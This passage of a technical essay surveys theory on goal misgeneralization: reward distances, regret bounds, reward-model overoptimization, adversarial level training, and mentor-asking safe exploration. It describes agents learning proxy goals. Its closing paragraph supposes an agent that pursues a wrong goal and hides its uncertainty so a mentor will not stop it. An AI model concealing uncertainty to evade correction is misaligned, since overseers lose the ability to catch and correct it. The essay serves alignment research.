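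Policy A, which runs to the end of every level, has no regret under the goal "reach the end", but that goal is far from the intended one. Policy B heads for the coin but gets it in only 40 of 100 levels. If we take the coin as its goal, the distance from the intended goal is zero and the relative regret is 0.6. A transfer bound like that of Ben-David and colleagues gives both policies the same number.

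### A distance between goals

The theorem needs a distance between reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on behaviour. Comparing reward values directly doesn't work, because a very small reward and its negative are almost identical as numbers yet rank all policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) constructs a family of distances that avoid this problem.

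Their calculation first removes two kinds of change to a reward function that never affect which of two policies is better. One is *potential shaping*, which gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole game these additions cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting state. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. The calculation then scales each reward function to a standard size and measures the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

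Suppose an agent makes a single choice of route. In a training level, one route leads to the end, where the coin is, and the other leads into a pit. In a new level, separate routes lead to the coin, the end without the coin, and the pit. To compare two reward functions for a single choice, we can subtract each function's average reward from its reward for each route, scale the resulting vectors to length 1, and take half the straight-line distance between them.

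| Goal | Rewards in the new level (coin, end, pit) | Distance from the intended goal in training | Distance in the new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin worth 1 (intended) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin worth 15, anything else 5 | 15, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin worth 1, end worth 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| End worth 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Coin costs 1 | −1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The goal "reach the end" is at distance 0 from the intended goal in training but 0.87 in the new level, so the theorem must measure distance in the target environment. Skalse and colleagues' distances allow this because they depend on how actions lead to outcomes, and one can calculate them for the environment in which the system will work.

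The distance in the third row covers imperfect agents as well as perfect ones, so it can be large even though an agent that pursued this goal perfectly would still take the coin. Suppose an agent gets the coin 80% of the time and otherwise falls into the pit. Under the goal in the third row, it earns 0.8 on average and could improve to 0.9 by always going to the bare end, where it would never get the coin. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives a rule of thumb that a distance near 0 means two goals rank policies almost identically and a distance near 1 means they rank them in almost opposite order. It puts unrelated goals near 0.5, but half the straight-line distance, which the table uses, puts them at about 0.71.

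Skalse and colleagues prove that their distances limit regret. For each environment there is a constant $U$ such that, if $g$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then

$$J^R(\pi_1)-J^R(\pi_2)\;\le\; U\cdot\Big(\max_\pi J^R(\pi)-\min_\pi J^R(\pi)\Big)\cdot d(g,R).$$

If someone changes a policy to improve it according to $g$, the intended return can fall by at most an amount proportional to the distance. There is also a matching lower bound. For any two goals, some such change lowers the intended return by at least a fixed fraction of that amount. No other distance with both properties can be better by more than a constant factor.

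The researchers tested the idea on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for an earlier measure called EPIC. The distance was harder to estimate in a larger environment. In Reacher, a simulated control task with continuous movements, they estimated how far four other rewards were from the true one and ranked them correctly. But the estimated distance for a reward equivalent to the true one was about 0.90 instead of 0, on a scale where the exact opposite was at 1.71. They think noise in the samples added up. Such an estimate can be used to tell which of two goals is closer to the intended one, but not to certify that a goal is close.

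A more basic difficulty is that someone has to write down both reward functions before comparing them. Developers may be able to write down $R$, but training gives them only a policy, without a statement of $g$.

### The trouble with "some goal"

A distance with this property also exposes a weakness in the theorem as stated above. Suppose both conditions hold for some $g$. Take the best policy for $R$, and alter it so that with probability $\varepsilon_{\text{cap}}$ it follows the worst policy for $g$ instead. This mixture earns no more under $g$ than $\hat\pi$ does, because $\hat\pi$ is within $\varepsilon_{\text{cap}}$ of the best. The alteration costs at most a share $\varepsilon_{\text{cap}}$ of the range of intended returns. By the inequality of Skalse and colleagues, switching from the mixture to $\hat\pi$ costs at most a further share $U\varepsilon_{\text{goal}}$. Therefore

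$$\frac{\max_\pi J^R(\pi)-J^R(\hat\pi)}{\max_\pi J^R(\pi)-\min_\pi J^R(\pi)}\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{cap}}+U\,\varepsilon_{\text{goal}} .$$

This transfer bound has one term for each failure, but a theorem that promises only "some goal" is equivalent, apart from constants, to an ordinary bound on the intended regret. The transfer bound gives one direction. For the converse, suppose the intended regret is small and choose $g=R$. The distance is then zero, and the condition on regret is just that the intended regret is small.

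Because we can choose $g$ freely, we can also change how much of the failure we attribute to each term, as we could when we split the regret into a goal part and a capability part.

A useful theorem must therefore specify which goal it refers to, and that goal must not be chosen because it makes the error terms small. The goal could come from a reward model inside the system, tests in other environments, or an analysis of the training method. Each bound must then hold on its own, so that the theory can show both that policy A is competent and that its goal is far from the intended one.

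### When a learned reward is accurate on average

The goal is easiest to identify when developers train a separate reward model and then optimize a policy against it. This is common for language models, where the reward model learns from people's judgements of different answers. One can then compare $g$ with those judgements on test data. Agreement on the test data is not enough, as Skalse and colleagues explain, because optimizing a policy changes which answers come up, and the reward model may be wrong about the new ones.

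A short calculation shows how much can go wrong. Suppose the true reward of an answer $x$ is $R(x)$, the learned reward is $g(x)$, and the average size of the error on the data is $\varepsilon$. The policy chooses the answer $\hat x$ with the highest learned reward, although a different answer $x^*$ is truly best. Write $\mu(x)$ for the share of the data that consists of answer $x$. Then

$$R(x^*)-R(\hat x)\;\le\;|g(x^*)-R(x^*)|+|g(\hat x)-R(\hat x)|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\min\{\mu(x^*),\mu(\hat x)\}} .$$

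The left-hand inequality holds because $g$ rates $\hat x$ at least as highly as $x^*$, so the errors on these two answers must together be at least as large as the shortfall. The right-hand inequality holds because a large error on a rare answer adds little to the average.

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the average error is 0.001, the regret is at most 0.1 when the best answer and the policy's answer each make up at least 1% of the data. If one of them makes up only 0.1%, the bound rises to 1, so the policy may have chosen the worst answer. Optimization makes this more likely, because an answer's unusually high learned reward is often higher than its true reward.

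*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) judges a reward model by the true reward that the resulting policy earns. It proves regret bounds for a simple class of bounded rewards that depend on the input through a single direction. The regret bounds have separate terms for errors in learning the reward and for a mismatch in how strongly the policy favours high rewards. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the effect of new prompts from that of a changed policy, and notes that the two call for different remedies. It also has a term for deliberately changing the objective by capping part of the penalty for departing from an earlier model. This term can remain even with unlimited evaluation data, because it measures a difference between two objectives rather than estimation error.

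So a single bound can separate a wrong objective from poor estimation, which is possible here because people wrote down both versions of the objective. Even a perfect reward model would not complete the theorem, because an agent can train on a correct reward and still learn something else, as the coin agent did with a reward that was correct throughout.

### Training on the levels that expose a proxy

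The theorem also has to cover situations that are rare in training but reveal a wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that maximizing the average return may not be enough. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels where pursuing the proxy perfectly can lose more than $C$ in intended return, and let $\beta$ be the share of such levels after the shift. On all other levels, pursuing the proxy perfectly loses no intended return. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, then some policy meets this standard, pursues the proxy perfectly after the shift and has an intended regret of more than $\beta C$.

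For example, suppose 1% of training levels expose the proxy, and training stops once the policy is within 0.01 of the best return. A policy that loses everything on the exposing levels still meets this criterion. If every level after the shift exposes the proxy and $C$ is 0.5, this policy's regret exceeds 0.5.

Their remedy is to train against an adversary that picks the levels on which the agent's regret is largest. The aim is to find

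$$\min_\pi\;\max_\Lambda\;G^R(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ ranges over all distributions of levels. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so this minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst distribution, and so on every other distribution too. The converse also holds: any policy with a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum.

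This strong guarantee doesn't require anyone to know the proxy in advance. But like a small transfer bound, it limits the two failures together without distinguishing them.

It also assumes that the adversary can reach the exposing levels and that the reward is reliable there. Hidden information weakens it further. Suppose two of the levels look identical but have the cheese behind different doors. Every policy has a regret of at least one half on an even mixture of the two, so training provides no incentive to reduce regret below one half on other levels, even those where the agent can see everything. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that refining the objective could fix this.

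They tested the theory in three small maze games, with between 0.001% and 10% of training levels exposing the proxy. With the standard method, which draws levels from a fixed mixture, a mouse that had usually found cheese in the corner kept going to the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. With the regret-based methods, which store levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly, 1% was enough. The most powerful version, which also made altered copies of stored levels and was given the best possible score for each level, worked at every nonzero share they tested. When no training level exposed the proxy, it worked only if the alterations could create such levels.

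The best possible score is usually impossible to compute outside small games, so the researchers estimated regret as the agent's highest return so far on a level minus its current return. This estimate can detect a wrong goal only if the agent has sometimes succeeded at the right one. With this estimate, the method that copied and altered levels did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests. The agent seldom achieved a high return by luck on the exposing levels, which had ten keys and only three chests. The estimate therefore missed much of the agent's regret, and the adversary didn't favour those levels.

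*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests another way to estimate the best score: training separate policies directly in the test environment. This also underestimates regret if those policies are far from optimal.

Comparing the agent's score with the best possible score is still essential. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that minimized the agent's return, and the resulting agents weren't competent on any kind of level. Such an adversary can choose impossible levels, where every policy earns nothing and the agent has nothing to learn.

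The researchers checked proxy return and return on levels that do not expose the proxy. These checks confirmed that the other low-scoring agents had generally kept their skills and were doing well on the proxy. The second check also showed that agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests did worse on levels with few keys and many chests, which they had never seen. Their good results on levels that expose the proxy would have hidden this loss of competence.

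### Competence at more than one goal

Regret under a single goal is a narrow measure of capability, because an agent that can cross pits to reach a wall can presumably cross them to reach other things. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) offers a way to define this broader capability exactly. It proves that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate *causal model* of its environment, which describes what influences what and how strongly.

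The proof shows how to read this model from the agent's choices. For example, a doctor must decide whether to treat patients for a disease that no test can detect. A right decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the best policy is to treat everyone if more than half have the disease. At present, 30% do. In a simulation, an experimenter gives the disease to a random share $q$ of patients and tells the doctor the value of $q$. The share who have it becomes $q+0.3(1-q)$, which passes one half at $q=2/7$. An observer who sees the doctor switch to treatment at $q=2/7$ can calculate that the original rate was 30%. Richens and Everitt use many such switching points to recover a whole network of causes, including relations between things the agent never observes.

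An observer learns less from an imperfect agent. If the doctor's score may fall short of the best by up to 0.1, the switch could come anywhere between about $q=0.21$ and $q=0.36$, and the observer can only narrow the rate to between about 22% and 36%. When the regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it.

Richens and Everitt also prove a result in the other direction, that anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good policies for any goal that depends on the variables in it. An agent that handles many shifts well for one goal must therefore have learned what it would need to know for many others. This is close to the notion of capability that the missing theorem needs. It also explains why an agent's competence doesn't show which goal it has, since the information that makes it robust would serve an unintended goal just as well.

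However, the observer in this example has to know the doctor's goal. Suppose the doctor thinks that leaving a sick patient untreated is twice as bad as treating a healthy one. The doctor should then treat when the rate exceeds one third, and a switch at $2/7$ would mean the doctor believes that only about 7% of patients were originally sick. An observer who doesn't know what the doctor values can't distinguish a well-informed doctor who weighs both mistakes equally from a badly informed one who thinks leaving illness untreated is worse. Richens and Everitt assume that the goal is known, so their theorem can't be used to discover it.

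The model also covers only things that affect the goal the agent pursues. If policy A's goal is to reach the end, the coin's position doesn't affect its success. The theorem then gives no reason to expect policy A's causal model to include coins, however robustly it reaches the wall. This agrees with Trinh and colleagues' suspicion that the CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin.

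The theorem's formal assumptions are also demanding. The agent must do well under every shift of a certain kind to every relevant part of the environment. Its decisions must not change the conditions that determine its score, which rules out games like CoinRun, where each move affects what the agent faces next. Richens and Everitt expect they can remove this last restriction. Even then, the theorem would show that an agent's policy contains certain information, not that the agent could quickly use it for a different goal.

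### From training data to a goal

None of these results predicts which goal an agent will learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they show when goal misgeneralization is possible and do not model inductive bias. An account of how inductive bias determines the learned goal would connect these results into a theorem that separates a wrong goal from lost competence.

Suppose an idealised learner considers two goals, "reach the end" with a probability of 0.9 and "get the coin" with a probability of 0.1, and rejects a goal as soon as pursuing it loses any reward. As long as the coin is always at the end, the probability of learning the intended goal stays at 10%, however many levels the learner sees. A single level with the coin elsewhere makes the learner reject "reach the end". If such levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training distribution, the probability of seeing none in $n$ levels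 is $(1-\alpha)^n$. With $\alpha=0.001$ and $n=10{,}000$, this probability is less than one in 20,000.

Neural networks do not learn this way. The training settings that Abdel Sadek and colleagues report imply that each mouse in the corner maze trained on roughly 1.5 million levels under the standard method. When 1% of those levels, or about 15,000, had cheese away from the corner, the mice still misgeneralized. A realistic theorem would have to explain why so much contrary evidence did not prevent this.

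The theory would also have to account for how the agent receives its information. In another of their mazes, cheese usually lies on a dish, and the dish is the proxy. The researchers repeated the dish's position in six layers of the agent's input to encourage the agent to learn the proxy. This changes neither the levels nor the reward, so a theorem about only those two things could not predict its effect. Training order also matters, since Brown and Young's agents kept some preference for the features of an earlier target.

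Some AI safety researchers argue informally that training will tend to produce capabilities more reliably than the intended goal. Almost any task rewards accurate predictions and good plans, and an agent that misunderstands the world can notice when its plans fail. The world doesn't correct a slightly wrong goal in this way, because the agent judges its plans, and any changes to its goal, by the goal it already has. This is a plausible reason to worry about goal misgeneralization in very capable systems, but it doesn't establish how likely the problem is or which wrong goal to expect. No published theorem seems to derive a trained network's goal from its data and training method, even for mazes as simple as these.

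### Limiting harm without identifying the goal

Perhaps developers can manage without such a theorem. On one view, a wrong goal matters only because it leads to bad behaviour. Supporters of this view also doubt that training could ever fully determine the goal. A robot that has learned to make coffee on an empty worktop may later find a vase in its way, and nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase is acceptable. These supporters would rather the system noticed that the situation is unfamiliar and then asked for help or did something safe.

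A group including one of Trinh's co-authors and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proved that this can work in principle. Their algorithm acts in an unknown environment where some mistakes are irreversible and it cannot restart. Most learning algorithms with guarantees try every kind of behaviour, which is reasonable only if the learner can recover from any mistake. This one can ask a mentor what to do. Over time, its performance approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

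The number of questions can keep growing even as the share of steps with a question falls. If it grew with the square root of the number of steps, for example, the algorithm would ask 1,000 questions in the first million steps and 10,000 in the first hundred million. For cases where no mentor is available, a related algorithm uses a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. It also reaches optimal performance in the long run, but under stronger assumptions.

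Neither algorithm has to distinguish a wrong goal from a missing skill. Policy A could ask for help when it sees a coin in an unusual place, and policy B when it meets a new obstacle. The mentor's advice could prevent both failures without anyone finding out which goal either policy was pursuing. Simple forms of caution may already help language models. Two of Trinh's co-authors, working with others, told language-model agents that they could quit a task and should do so if they couldn't rule out negative consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, this raised the agents' safety by 0.4 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03.

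This approach still needs some knowledge of the task. An agent can ask less often only if it can apply the mentor's answer in one situation to others, so it has to recognise which situations are alike in the ways that matter. Moving the coin changes very little of the picture but changes what the agent should do, and Trinh and colleagues' detectors mostly failed to detect the move. A developer must already know something about the intended objective to build a detector that treats the coin's position as important.

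The safe option also depends on the setting. Doing nothing is harmless in a platform game but dangerous for a car on a railway crossing. And a mentor has to answer correctly and quickly enough, which gets harder as the number of agents grows.

The agent must also be willing to ask the mentor. An agent that competently pursues a wrong goal might hide its uncertainty because the mentor would stop it. Supporters of the approach accept this and don't intend it to catch agents that already have wrong goals. They hope to use it in training to build agents that are uncertain about their own objective and so have a reason to ask. If such an agent later causes harm without asking, its developers will again have to find out whether it failed to recognise an unfamiliar situation or recognised it and had a goal that asking would not serve.
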